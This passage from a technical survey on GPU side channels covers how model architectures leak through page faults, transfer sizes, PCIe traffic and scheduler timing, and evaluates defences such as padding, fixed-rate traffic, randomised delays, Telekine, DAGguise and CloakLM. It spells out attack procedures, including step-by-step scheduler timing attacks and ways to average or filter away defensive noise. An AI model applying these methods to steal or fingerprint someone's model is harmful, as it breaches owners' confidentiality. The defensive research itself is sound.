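The fault pointer may matter more than Gu, Valdez and colleagues suggest. They rate the risk as low because memory faults are infrequent, citing errors such as out-of-bounds accesses. But under unified memory, page faults are routine and pass through the same kind of buffer.

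A host that watched both the pointer and the bounce buffer could, in principle, distinguish faults that are followed by a large transfer from faults that are not. UMProbe uses the same difference to separate convolutional layers from pooling layers. Nobody has shown this attack in confidential mode, and the driver's batching would blur the boundaries between layers. It is still wise to treat the pointer as a possible leak for a model that migrates pages during inference.

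The commands that erase freed memory could reveal how much memory a model used when it shuts down. That figure might be enough to pick the model from a short list, but it would not reveal the layer order. Gu, Valdez and colleagues recommend encrypting the message headers and making the control processor's response times constant or noisy. They reported their findings to NVIDIA but did not build or test these changes.

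Protection also varies between GPU generations. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or its NVLink connections, and that the B100 encrypts both. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU confidential mode for Hopper, traffic between the GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted. An attacker who tapped those connections could read the data exchanged between layers on different GPUs and see its size, although this would take more skill than attaching a probe to PCIe.

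### What NVIDIA promises

In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur do not promise that confidential mode will hide a program's pattern of activity. They list software attacks, basic physical attacks and replayed messages among the threats the mode addresses, and they exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. For devices attached to the PCIe bus, the stated goal is to prevent leaks of data or code.

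The white paper's section on side-channel attacks covers the server's remote-management controller and a hardware debugging port, and a separate passage covers performance counters. Neither mentions the timing or size of encrypted transfers.

Independent researchers interpret the scope similarly. Yang and Jog write that NVIDIA's threat model does not claim to eliminate side channels, and Yang and colleagues say that side channels on the GPU remain possible in confidential mode. Wang and Oswald conclude in their survey that the risks of extending protected execution from CPUs to GPUs are still uncertain. Gu, Valdez and colleagues do expect encryption to make it harder to reconstruct a model from bus traffic, which is reasonable because some earlier attacks read the contents directly.

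### Protection against each observer

For a model that stays in GPU memory, most of these signals appear only during loading and shutdown. A model whose pages keep moving during inference is harder to defend.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine, and only the driver inside that machine uses it. This assignment, rather than encryption, keeps other tenants off the GPU and gives each tenant a separate driver. Encryption alone would not stop a spy who measures contention.

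A tenant on a different GPU in the same server may still detect contention for the CPU's memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, this leak levelled off once the victim's transfers covered about 24 MB. A driver might therefore weaken the leak by accident if it kept reusing a much smaller bounce buffer, but not if it spread its buffers over many pages.

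Encryption protects the weights from a bus probe but does not by itself protect the architecture. UMProbe's three page signals are all times or sizes rather than page contents, but Wang and colleagues tested them only without encryption, so the attack's accuracy against encrypted traffic is unknown. The attacker would have to learn what encrypted faults and transfers look like, and batching would make some of them hard to separate. But an attacker could rent or buy a similar server, run known networks in confidential mode and retrain on the resulting traces.

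A privileged host can do more than the probe. It can watch the bounce buffer, the message headers and the fault pointer, and record when each one changes. It can also shut down the virtual machine, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service. If the tenant then restarts the same model, the host gets another loading trace to average with the first. A tenant should therefore treat repeated unexplained restarts as a possible attack.

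NVIDIA's planned alternative to the bounce buffer is inline encryption, in which compatible CPUs and Blackwell GPUs encrypt traffic in hardware as it enters the link. This would remove the slow software step and the staging area that the host can watch. Larger layers would still keep the link busy for longer, unless another measure made the transfers look alike.

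## Padding transfers to fixed sizes and rates

Encryption leaves the size and timing of page transfers visible, so hiding them means sending extra data, delaying real data, or both. To defend against UMProbe, Wang and colleagues suggest splitting or padding migrated data to a fixed size, sending it at a fixed rate, and using dummy data to cover the real traffic. They also suggest postponing or reordering page faults, and using trusted hardware that keeps other tenants off the GPU. They expect the padding to use a lot of PCIe bandwidth and slow the GPU down, but did not measure either effect.

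### Padding each layer's weights

Padding adds the most overhead when a few layers are much larger than the rest, which is common in image networks. For example, a network might have seven convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and channel counts of 3 → 16 → 32 → 64 → 128 → 256 → 512 → 1,024. The layer-size formula gives 1,728 bytes of weights for the first layer and 18,874,368 for the last, which is three quarters of the 25,161,408-byte total.

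If the driver pads every layer to the size of the largest, the traffic grows by a factor of:

7 × 18,874,368 ÷ 25,161,408 = 5.25

Rounding each layer up to whole 2 MB blocks is much cheaper. The layers then take 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 9 blocks, or 17 in total:

17 × 2,097,152 ÷ 25,161,408 = 1.42

| Padding rule | Traffic | Sizes an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00× | Seven different sizes |
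| The driver's usual 64 KB units | 1.01× | 1, 1, 2, 5, 18, 72 and 288 units |
| Whole 2 MB blocks | 1.42× | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 9 blocks |
| Two permitted sizes, 2 MB and 18 MB | 1.92× | Five small layers, then two large ones |
| Every layer padded to 18 MB | 5.25× | Seven equal layers |

Rounding to 2 MB blocks makes the five smallest layers look alike but barely protects the other two. A three-block transfer holds between 4 and 6 MB of weights. With 3 × 3 filters, the number of input channels times the number of output channels must lie between about 116,500 and 174,800. Designers usually choose powers of two for channel counts, and the only power of two in that range is 131,072, which is 256 × 512. The same reasoning gives 524,288, or 512 × 1,024, for the nine-block transfer. Other splits are possible, such as 128 × 1,024, but the neighbouring layers' channel counts rule some out.

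*NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024), a study of accelerators built specifically for neural networks, calls this kind of reasoning a side-information attack. The study found that layer sizes in current networks follow regular numerical patterns, which greatly reduces the number of candidates.

Padding every layer to 18 MB hides the differences between layers but still reveals that seven of them have weights. It also reveals the exact size of the largest layer, because the owner chose the padding to match it. A 32 MB limit shared by several models would hide that size too, but would raise traffic to 9.3 times the original.

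The driver also has to encrypt the padding, or an observer could recognise it. At the 1.3 GB/s that Yang and Jog measured for encrypted page migration, encrypting the weights takes 0.02 seconds without padding and 0.10 seconds with full padding. The padding doesn't have to take up much GPU memory, since the driver can keep overwriting one scratch buffer.

Packing the layers together may add less traffic than padding each one. If the weights sit next to each other in memory and the driver always moves whole 2 MB blocks, this network fits into 12 blocks with 4,416 bytes to spare, so there is almost no extra traffic. The first block contains the first five layers and the start of the sixth. An observer would see bursts of 1, 2 and 9 blocks instead of seven separate transfers. Nobody has tested this, and page faults on each layer's output buffer could still show where one layer ends and the next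 begins.

### Why equal sizes are not enough

If the driver sends everything in identical 2 MB blocks, an attacker can no longer read a layer's size from a single transfer but can still count the blocks in each burst. Padding every layer to the same number of blocks, say nine, makes the count useless too, but the attacker can still time the gaps between bursts. The GPU computes a layer before it needs the next one's weights, so each gap lasts roughly as long as the computation, which depends on the layer's shape.

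A fault with no transfer after it is another clue, because it suggests a pooling layer, which has no weights. To hide this, the driver would have to send a dummy transfer of the standard size after every such fault, which would add more traffic than the table shows.

A fixed rate removes the gaps and the bursts. At each tick, the driver sends a real block if one is waiting and a dummy block if not, so the stream looks the same whichever layer is running. The stream must continue while the service is idle, because one that starts and stops with each request shows how much data the request needed.

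The owner then has to choose between delay and wasted bandwidth. Suppose a service answers ten requests per second and must transfer the 12 packed blocks for each one. At full speed, a 50 GB/s link would carry them in 0.5 ms.

| Time between blocks | Time to send 12 blocks | Bandwidth reserved | Share of blocks with real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 60 ms | 0.42 GB/s | 60% |
| 1 ms | 12 ms | 2.1 GB/s | 12% |
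| 0.1 ms | 1.2 ms | 21 GB/s | 1.2% |

At the slowest of these rates, the service's backlog keeps growing if it receives more than about 16 requests per second. The owner cannot speed up the stream to match demand without revealing that demand has risen. *NetShaper* (2023) describes the same problem in internet traffic, where sending fixed-size packets at a constant rate is secure but wastes bandwidth or adds delay when the workload is bursty.

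Sending data at a fixed rate wastes the least bandwidth when the link is already busy. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, SGLang used the link almost continuously while streaming weights from CPU memory. Sending those weights in equal pieces at a steady rate should therefore need few dummy transfers, though this is untested. An observer who could time each token would still learn roughly how large the model is.

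Unified memory makes a fixed rate hard to achieve because the driver cannot control when the GPU reports a fault. Even if the driver sends pages on a fixed schedule, fault reports from the GPU still arrive at irregular times.

### Telekine

Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Telekine*, avoided this problem by turning unified memory off. Their system protects a cloud GPU's user from a host that controls all the software on the server. The application and the GPU programming library run on the user's own machine, and an untrusted program in the cloud relays encrypted commands to the GPU. For neural networks, it works as follows:

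1. Telekine reduces the application's requests to two types, kernel launches and memory copies, and puts them in separate queues.
2. It pads each launch command to 320 bytes and splits or pads the copies into 1 MB pieces.
3. Every 15 ms it sends 512 launches, and every 30 ms it sends 1 MB in each direction. If there is not enough real work, it sends launches that do nothing and copies of dummy data.
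4. A kernel that needs new data waits on the GPU until the data arrives with the right tag. To collect a result, the user's machine keeps copying back a buffer until the expected tag appears in it, so the host cannot tell which copy contained the result.

To demonstrate the leak, Hunt and colleagues timed each kernel of ResNet50, an image classifier, on an AMD GPU. Their attack used these times to identify the kind of image the network was processing, with an accuracy of 78% when there were two possible kinds and 42% when there were four. With only the total running time, which Telekine leaves visible by default, the attack did little better than guessing.

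These figures concern the privacy of the input, not of the architecture, and Hunt and colleagues did not test extraction. The image attack was also much weaker in preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs.

Telekine should hide the layer sequence from the host, because its three test networks all used the same schedule. Total running time is less well protected. With 256 images per batch, ResNet50 took 1,195 ms, DenseNet 1,163 ms and InceptionV3 1,806 ms, so a host that could see when a job started and ended could easily pick out InceptionV3. Telekine lets users disguise the total time, but they must choose to do so and accept the extra delay.

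The schedule can also leak information about the workload. Graph-processing programs used 32 launches per interval instead of 512, so the host could distinguish them from neural networks. An owner who tunes the schedule to one model for speed risks making that model identifiable from its schedule.

The cost depends heavily on how much work each request contains. These are the times for ResNet50 with a simulated network delay of 10 ms for a round trip:

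| Images per batch | Unprotected | Telekine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 273 ms | 13.7× |
| 8 | 42 ms | 270 ms | 6.4× |
| 64 | 233 ms | 389 ms | 1.7× |
| 256 | 988 ms | 1,195 ms | 1.2× |

A chatbot or a vehicle that handles one input at a time would slow down the most. Telekine suits training better because the GPU computes for longer between exchanges. Training took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected local GPU, and the fixed schedule accounted for only 3 to 6 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from controlling the GPU over a network. When the round trip took 50 ms, the slowdown rose to between 30% and 109%.

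Telekine's transfer rate would be too low for a large language model. At 1 MB every 30 ms, 14 GB of weights would take seven minutes to load. The prototype's traffic had to fit within a 1 Gbps internet connection, whereas a trusted program on the same server could use the much faster PCIe link. Hunt and colleagues kept the application out of the cloud because the protected CPU environments of the time did not defend against side channels.

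The design also requires a GPU that accepts empty launches, takes commands from its queue at a steady rate and hides when each kernel finishes. The prototype ran on ordinary AMD GPUs and only simulated the overhead of encrypting launch commands. When a program used two GPUs, the prototype sent data between them through the user's machine. Direct copies over NVLink would be much faster but would need their own fixed rate, since *NVBleed* could identify applications from NVLink traffic.

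### Dummy traffic that an attacker can filter out

Padding fails if the attacker can separate it from the real data. *Hermes Attack* (2020), which shows how to steal models by recording PCIe traffic, considers a defence in which a second process sends misleading commands. The attacker can filter out these commands because each process uses its own GPU channel, or command path. Dummy transfers should therefore come from the same process as the real ones and go through the same encryption.

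Shrivastava and Sarangi give several examples of filtering on neural-network accelerators. One defence hid 1,568 real memory writes by adding 784 dummy ones, but the next layer never read the dummy data, so an attacker could discard it. Another added an average of 22,400 to a layer's traffic. An attacker who learns that number, perhaps from an insider, can average the traffic over many runs and subtract it. Shrivastava and Sarangi broke six published defences with such methods, using at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

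Their attacker can read memory addresses in plain text, so filtering is easier than on an encrypted PCIe link. Averaging works in both settings, however. If a driver adds a random amount of padding to each layer, an attacker can work out the layer's size from the average or smallest transfer over many runs. Rounding up to a common size is safer because every run gives the same rounded number, and the attacker learns only a range.

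*NeuroPlug* compresses the data and packs it into fixed-size bins that do not line up with layers. The visible traffic then depends partly on how well the data compresses, which is hard to predict for later layers. NeuroPlug ran 15% faster than the closest earlier design and, by the paper's own calculation, multiplies the number of architectures an attacker must consider by about 10⁷⁰. That makes it a good defence against extraction, but the figure is weaker evidence of protection against fingerprinting from a short list of known models. NeuroPlug would also need new hardware, so nobody can add it to an existing GPU.

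Carelessly designed dummy traffic can achieve very little. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) reports that fake memory traffic only slightly reduced the accuracy of the recovered layer sequence. It suggests, but does not test, dummy operations that write data and then read it back to imitate the connections between layers.

### A padding test with a retrained attacker

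*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel* provides newer measurements. A spy on one GPU tries to infer how much CPU memory a victim on another GPU is writing to. To defend against this, a victim with a small working set touches extra pages until its memory footprint matches that of a larger working set. The researchers call this defence footprint flattening.

The attacker was retrained on padded traces to distinguish a small working set from a large one, so a blind guess is right half the time.

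| Padded working set | Retrained attacker's accuracy | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 96% | 100% |
| 64 MB | 70% | 43% |
| 256 MB | 47% | None detected |

Partial padding left the attacker with nearly half of the original advantage. Full padding made the two cases indistinguishable in this test, but with only about 33 trials per condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 56%. A small leak could remain, and an attacker who watched long enough might exploit it.

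This defence requires the victim to touch 256 MB of memory continually. The researchers have not measured how this affects speed or energy use, and they do not claim that the effect is small. The defence also doesn't hide how fast the victim writes, which still affects the spy's timings once the working set is large. A complete version would need to fix the write rate as well as the working set. The experiment hid only the amount of memory in use, so its accuracy figures don't apply to layer lists.

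### Traffic shapers from CPU memory

Designers of CPU memory controllers have looked for ways to avoid the waste of a rigid schedule. They usually assume the attacker is a program on another core that times its own memory requests. In a design called Fixed Service, each tenant gets regular slots for its requests, and a slot stays empty if its tenant has nothing to send. If just one of eight tenants is busy, it can still use only an eighth of the bandwidth.

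*Camouflage* (2017) is more flexible. It delays requests and adds fake ones until the gaps between them follow a preset distribution, which lets the designer trade security for speed. But Deutsch, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *DAGguise* that the distribution does not fix the order of the gaps. If it includes one gap of 200 cycles and one of 400, the victim's activity can still determine which comes first. This would be a serious flaw in a defense for neural networks, because an extraction attack tries to recover the order of events.

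DAGguise also fixes the order of requests. Its shaper follows a public pattern in which each request goes out a set time after an earlier one finishes. When a request is due, the shaper sends a real one if a suitable one is waiting, and a fake one otherwise. If other programs delay one request, the requests that depend on it also go out later, so the protected program uses less bandwidth when memory is busy.

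Deutsch and colleagues used an automated solver to prove that a spy's response times do not depend on the victim's requests. The proof covers a simplified memory controller in which every access takes two cycles. In simulations of more realistic hardware, the whole system ran 10% slower than without protection on two cores, and 34% slower on eight cores with four protected programs. These systems were 6% and 12% faster, respectively, than with an improved version of Fixed Service. Compared with Fixed Service on two cores, the neighbouring programs ran 20% faster on average, while the protected program ran 7% slower.

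A version for GPU transfers would need some changes. To save energy, the simulated shaper adjusts the timing as if it had carried out its fake requests, without actually doing so. This fools a neighbour, but an attacker probing the bus would see that the traffic is missing. Deutsch and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, and their design does not hide when a program ends.

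DAGguise also sets its pattern by profiling the program it protects. This is safe when the secret is the program's input, but a pattern fitted to one neural network could reveal which network is running. To avoid this, the owner would have to use the same pattern for several models, even though it would suit some of them badly.

### What padding does to neighbours

Padding also takes bandwidth from other tenants, and they can measure the effect. In *LockedDown*, Side, Yao and Zhang built a spy program that repeatedly copies data to the GPU and times each copy. With pinned memory, the program could use 77% of the PCIe link's bandwidth, compared with about 30% with ordinary memory, which kept the link busy enough to reveal other programs' transfers. Two virtual machines sharing a GPU through vGPU could communicate this way at up to 90 kilobits per second. On desktop computers, the spy program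 identified with up to 95.2% accuracy which of 100 websites a user was visiting.

A constant stream of dummy traffic should hinder both this spy and a bus probe, because the spy's copies would be delayed by about the same amount whatever the victim was doing. It would also delay every other tenant. If the victim in the earlier example reserves 21 GB/s of a 50 GB/s link, a neighbour needs 0.48 seconds instead of 0.28 to load 14 GB of weights. *CloakLM* (2026) sends extra traffic only when the link has spare bandwidth, but even this could briefly delay a neighbour whose transfer starts while that traffic is being sent.

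Side and colleagues suggest giving each virtual machine its own time slots on the link, so that the delays a spy measures would no longer depend on its neighbours. A bus probe could still reveal which slots were empty, so a victim facing both observers would also have to fill its own slots with dummy data. The dummy data would not slow the neighbours further, since they could not have used those slots anyway. Neither the slots alone nor the combination has a published test on GPUs.

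Side and colleagues also consider removing pinned memory from CUDA, which would hamper the spy but slow down many ordinary programs. Their third suggestion is to look for tenants that transfer data constantly. This would raise false alarms about tenants who pad their traffic to a fixed rate, because they also transfer data constantly.

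## Randomising the timing, order and placement of memory activity

Randomising memory activity makes every trace look different, so a spy who sees only one trace cannot tell which features come from the network. However, a spy who can watch the same network many times can often remove the randomness. Sending traffic at a fixed rate instead makes every trace look the same, but it uses bandwidth even when the service is idle.

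A defender can delay or reorder page faults, add random accesses such as extra memory barriers, or shuffle where data is placed, as a random-fill TLB does.

| Method | Signals it disturbs | Signals it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or reordering faults | Fault and migration times, and the order of pages within a layer | Migration sizes, total traffic and the order of layers |
| Adding random accesses | Access counts, transfer sizes and the delays that other tenants measure | The real accesses, which still happen in the same order |
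| Shuffling where data lies | Addresses, and sometimes the order in which weights load | Transfer sizes, and how long each layer takes to run |

### Delaying and reordering page faults

Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having the driver reorder page faults. The driver can only reorder faults it has already received, and the GPU does not raise a layer's faults until the previous layer has written its output. Holding faults back to collect a larger batch does not help, because the next layer cannot start until the driver has served the current layer's faults. Reordering can therefore shuffle the pages within a layer, but it does not change how much data the layer needs or the order in which the layers run.

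Networks with parallel branches allow a little more freedom in ordering layers. Two branches of three layers each can interleave in 6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20 ways. A ResNet block with three layers on its main path and one on its shortcut has only four possible orders, and a spy who retrains on all four still sees the same layers.

Weights do not depend on the input, so the driver could fetch them early and in random order. The seven-layer network from the padding examples has 7! = 5,040 possible loading orders. The driver can choose freely among them only if the GPU has room for all the weights at once, and in that case the owner could leave them there. A random order also leaves the sizes visible. Each layer in that network is larger than the one before, so a spy can recover the order by sorting the transfers by size.

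The driver can delay a fault at any point, but the GPU threads that need the data have to wait. On a 50 GB/s link, transfers of 1,152 KB and 4,608 KB differ by only 0.07 ms. To hide that difference with noise whose standard deviation is five times as large, the driver could add a delay drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.2 ms. This would add an average of 0.6 ms per layer, or 12 ms for a network with 20 such layers.

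### How a spy averages noise away

Noise five times as large as the signal seems like strong protection, and it is if the spy gets only one measurement. Suppose two types of layer differ by 1 unit of time, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 units. The spy measures the same layer n times, averages the results and picks the closer type. If the noise is independent from one run to the next, the chance of picking the wrong type is:

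error = Φ(−d × √n ÷ 2σ)

Here d is the difference between the layers, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Observations | Noise left in the average | Spy's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 units | 46% |
| 10 | 1.6 units | 38% |
| 100 | 0.5 units | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 units | 0.08% |

A random guess would be wrong 50% of the time. If recovering a layer list took 20 independent choices like this one, the spy would get all of them right about 3% of the time after 100 observations and 98% of the time after 1,000. The defender would need noise of 158 units to keep the error rate at 46% after 1,000 observations.

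A spy can easily collect repeated observations during inference, because the service runs the same layers in the same order for every request. If the service answers ten requests per second, the spy gets 1,000 observations in 100 seconds. Language models can leak information even faster, since they run all their layers for each token and often consist of many identical blocks. A model with 32 such blocks runs the same block structure 9,600 times to produce a 300-token answer.

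A spy can defeat random delays more effectively by taking the shortest of many timings than by averaging them. A driver can only add time to a fault, so the shortest time in a large sample is close to the true one. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 5 units. After 100 observations, a spy who uses the shortest time is wrong about once in a billion tries, assuming no other noise. If the delays are instead spread evenly over 17.3 units, which gives the same standard deviation, the spy is wrong about 0.13% of the time.

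Random delays also add up across layers. After 20 layers with 5 units of noise each, the start of the next layer varies by about 22 units, so the spy has to line up the traces before comparing them. A spy with a bus probe can do this by looking for the start of each transfer, but a tenant who only measures contention would find it harder.

Adding random amounts of dummy data has the same weakness and can require more data than padding. Migration size barely varies between runs, so the defender has to supply nearly all the noise. For example, if two layers have 2,304 KB and 4,608 KB of weights, noise with a standard deviation five times the difference would require between 0 and 39 MB of dummy data per layer, or 19.5 MB on average. Padding the smaller layer to match the larger one takes only 2.25 MB and hides the difference in size on every run.

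Randomly varying the prefetcher's threshold would use less bandwidth. However, prefetching only fills in 2 MB blocks that the layer has already accessed, and a large layer needs nearly all the data in those blocks anyway.

### Noise that resists averaging

Averaging works because the noise changes from run to run while the signal stays the same. If the defender chooses a secret random delay once for each layer and reuses it in every run, the spy's average settles on the true time plus that delay. With fixed delays that vary by 5 units between layers, the error in the earlier example stays at 46% however many runs the spy averages.

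Partly fixed noise also helps. If the noise in any two runs has a correlation of ρ, the noise left after averaging is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With 5 units of noise and a correlation of only 0.04, this never falls below 1 unit, so the spy's error never falls below 31%.

The fixed part of the delay has to differ between layers. If another workload slows every layer in a run by the same amount, the spy can cancel the effect by comparing layers within that run. The fixed part also has to stay the same across restarts, or the spy could average it out over many of them. Each installation needs its own secret delays, or an attacker could buy the same device and measure them.

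Fixed delays protect less well against fingerprinting, because the spy can use the whole network's running time. Over 20 layers, independent delays of this size change the total by about 22 units. If two known models differ by 100 units in total, the spy confuses them only about 1% of the time, even though it can't tell individual layers apart. Fixed delays also give each installation its own stable pattern, which could help a spy recognise the same job when it runs again.

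### Measuring a victim's turns on the GPU

In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues tested how well an attacker copes with background noise. Their attack times the GPU's scheduler and does not rely on competition for memory or caches, so shuffling pages would not stop it.

When programs share an NVIDIA GPU through time slicing, each gets a turn of up to about 2 ms, and the turn ends early if the program runs out of work. The spy uses this to measure the victim's turns:

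1. The spy records the time and launches a kernel with a single thread that runs an empty loop for 2.5 ms, slightly too long for one turn.
2. The GPU runs the first 2.1 ms of the loop, gives the victim a turn and then runs the remaining 0.4 ms.
3. The spy records the time again and subtracts the 2.5 ms loop and about 0.2 ms of overhead. A total of 3.2 ms therefore means that the victim's turn lasted 0.5 ms.

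By repeating these steps, the spy gets a series of turn lengths that depends on the victim's kernels.

Kim and colleagues ran the attack on three consumer GPUs while a victim trained one of 20 image networks from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families. They trained a classifier on traces from 100 epochs of each network, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The average F1 score was 94.4%, and it was nearly the same whether the victim used images that the attacker had profiled (94.8%) or different ones (94.0%).

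This is fingerprinting, although the study calls it model recovery. The victims were training their networks, and the study does not report a score for inference. Training repeats the same operations for a long time, which gives the spy more data.

The noise test used one, two or three background copies of another GPU program on an RTX 4090. The table shows F1 scores for each combination of noise levels during profiling and during the attack.

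| Copies during profiling | One during attack | Two during attack | Three during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
| Two | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| Three | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The average was 85.9% when the noise levels matched and 67.7% when they differed. Without background programs, the score on this GPU was 95.8%. The attacker kept about 89% of the original advantage over a blind guess (5%) with matched noise and 69% with mismatched noise.

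The matched score is the better guide for a defender, because an attacker can retrain. Kim and colleagues note that a spy can use NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool to see how many processes are running and how busy the GPU is, then adapt the attack. They did not try training one classifier on a mixture of noise levels, which might recover some of the lost accuracy. Adding more noise did not reliably help the defender, since the matched attack did slightly better with three background programs than with one. The background programs also take GPU time from the victim, which gets only about a quarter of it when three are busy and every program gets equal turns.

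They propose several countermeasures but tested none of them. One limits the event timer that the spy uses, another separates tenants with MIG, and the rest change how the GPU assigns turns.

A defence could vary the maximum length of a turn. NVIDIA's DRIVE OS, for its Tegra chips, already allows three limits, depending on a program's priority. If the system changed the limit when it detected a possible attack, a 2.5 ms loop might no longer capture exactly one turn. But the spy found the original limit by trying loops of different lengths and could find a new one the same way, so the limit would have to change faster than the spy could measure it. Even then, victim turns shorter than the lowest limit would keep their natural lengths.

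Another defence is to make all turns equally long by giving each application the same number of GPU shares in Kubernetes, which many operators use to manage containers. The default scheduler already sets an equal maximum, but the leak comes from turns that end early. The GPU would therefore have to wait until the end of each turn, even if the application had finished, and reserve turns for tenants with no work. If a victim needed 0.5 ms of every 2 ms turn, the GPU would sit idle for 75% of the victim's reserved time.

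### CloakLM

*CloakLM* randomises where a model's weights lie in GPU memory. Its purpose is to stop someone who has copied the GPU's memory or recorded the PCIe bus from rebuilding a working model. It is a software change of about 300 lines to PyTorch and vLLM, and it has three parts:

- **Bus traffic:** CloakLM sends harmless reads and writes over the PCIe link, which slows down anyone copying data across it and adds noise to a recording.
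- **Layer shuffling:** when the model loads, CloakLM transfers its layers in random order and gives them shuffled virtual addresses.
- **Page remapping:** CloakLM scatters the weights over non-adjacent 2 MB pages of physical memory, and can rearrange them while the service is running. The virtual addresses stay the same, so the model's kernels need no changes.

The tests used L40S GPUs and language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, except for the bus-recording test, which used a small image classifier.

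| Measurement | Default | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Address ranges on adjacent physical pages, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Address ranges on adjacent physical pages, Qwen 3 14B | 95.6% | 1.6% |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about 8 hours | 11 GB | Under 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a two-class classifier rebuilt from bus traffic | About 90% | About 50% |

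In the memory-copy test, the attacker knew the architecture and had one input with its correct output. The attacker grouped adjacent pages and tried different orders until the model produced that output. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages of 2 MB, and if CloakLM scatters them all, they have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

The extra bus traffic added 9 seconds to loading for the 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter one. Rearranging the pages took between 1.6 and 3 seconds. The researchers measured no slowdown in inference between rearrangements, and they describe overall performance as stable with one rearrangement every 1,500 iterations. But the delay may still matter for a fast service. If one iteration takes 20 ms, 1,500 iterations take 30 seconds, and a 1.6-second pause would add about 5%.

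These results are not evidence about timing leaks, because the researchers exclude timing attacks and their tests assume that the attacker already knows the architecture. The fall in classifier accuracy to 50%, which is chance for two classes, also does not show that the layers were hidden. An attacker who recovered every layer but put the weights in the wrong places could get the same accuracy.

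Shuffling can also protect weights without hiding any of the architecture. If a language model has 32 structurally identical blocks, an attacker needs to know which weights belong in which block to make a working copy, but can learn the architecture without knowing this.

### CloakLM and the attacks it was tested against

CloakLM's description of two earlier attacks differs from the original papers in ways that affect how much protection its results demonstrate.

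CloakLM wrongly credits Zhang and colleagues with an attack that copies a victim's GPU memory at high speed over an idle PCIe link. Their attack was a TLB covert channel between MIG instances. At its top speed of 31 kilobits per second, the channel would take about 48 days to send the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. They also built a fast memory copier, but as a research tool inside a modified NVIDIA driver. Anyone able to install it on a victim's machine would already control the driver, which CloakLM assumes is trustworthy.

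Zhang and colleagues built that tool to study GPU page tables, and they found every running program's page table in the copied memory. These tables contain the virtual-to-physical mappings that CloakLM is meant to hide. An attacker with a complete copy of GPU memory might therefore be able to put the pages back in virtual order without trying permutations, leaving only the layer shuffling in place. CloakLM's designers accept that an attacker who can read these mappings can defeat it, but they did not test an attacker who looks for them in the copied memory. Zhang and colleagues worked on GPU generations older than the L40S, so a new test would have to confirm that their method still works.

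CloakLM also describes *Hermes Attack* inaccurately, saying that it trains reconstruction models and relies on layers crossing the bus in order. *Hermes Attack* instead uses a database that links the code of each GPU kernel to a layer type. It then follows the memory addresses in the kernel-launch commands to find which layer feeds which, and where each layer's weights came from. Loading the layers in a different order should not stop this, because the launch commands still contain the addresses that the GPU uses.

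CloakLM had no bus probe, so it emulated the attack by recording the order, size and timing of data transfers in software. The emulated attack failed against shuffling. However, CloakLM does not mention recording launch commands, so the emulation seems to have lacked the information that the original attack relied on. CloakLM argues that launches reveal little in modern language-model servers, which use CUDA Graphs to replay a recorded sequence of kernels. If so, the protection would come from CUDA Graphs rather than from shuffling, and CloakLM did not test that protection.

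Adding bus traffic may not help much against the original attack, which needed only one inference and already discarded at least 98% of the packets it recorded. However, the extra traffic could fill the probe's storage. The probe in *Hermes Attack* could store 4 GB in each direction, and traffic at 30 GB/s in one direction would fill that in about 0.13 seconds. An attacker would then need a larger buffer or a probe that filters packets as it records them.

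### Randomised page migration

Nobody appears to have published a test of randomised page migration against an attacker who retrained on the randomised traces. CloakLM moves pages within GPU memory but was not tested against a timing attack, and Kim and colleagues' matched-noise test involved scheduling rather than migration. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose defences against PAGE404 that separate tenants and add no randomness.

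Randomly delaying migrations on Grace Hopper would slow programs relatively little. Migrations triggered by access counters do not stall the GPU thread, so the driver could delay them without stopping the program, although the program would read from slower CPU memory for longer. If the random delays were independent and five times as large as the effect of the victim's activity, a spy taking 2,500 samples per second, the rate PAGE404 used against language models, could average out most of the noise with 1,000 samples in 0.4 seconds. The delays might therefore hide brief events, but probably not the loading of a model that takes several seconds.

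Shuffling the victim's pages in CPU memory could disrupt PAGE404's other leak, because a page's physical address determines which set of access counters it uses. But the driver would have to move those pages, which could delay the spy's migrations and reveal when the victim was active.

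## Changing the network's execution trace

A model's owner can alter the network once so that it runs different layers but gives the same answers. Random delays change from run to run, so a spy can average them away, but averaging runs of the altered network only gives a clearer picture of that network. The spy still has to work out the original. The owner needs the model's weights and control over how it compiles, but no help from the GPU vendor or the cloud operator.

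### How the answers stay the same

Consider a tiny fully connected layer that receives the inputs 1 and 2 and computes two outputs:

a = (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5

b = (3 × 1) − (1 × 2) = 1

ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, leaves both unchanged. The next layer then computes 2a + 4b = 14. The owner can change the trace in several ways and still get 14:

- Split the layer, which researchers call branching. One kernel computes a, another computes b, and a third joins the results.
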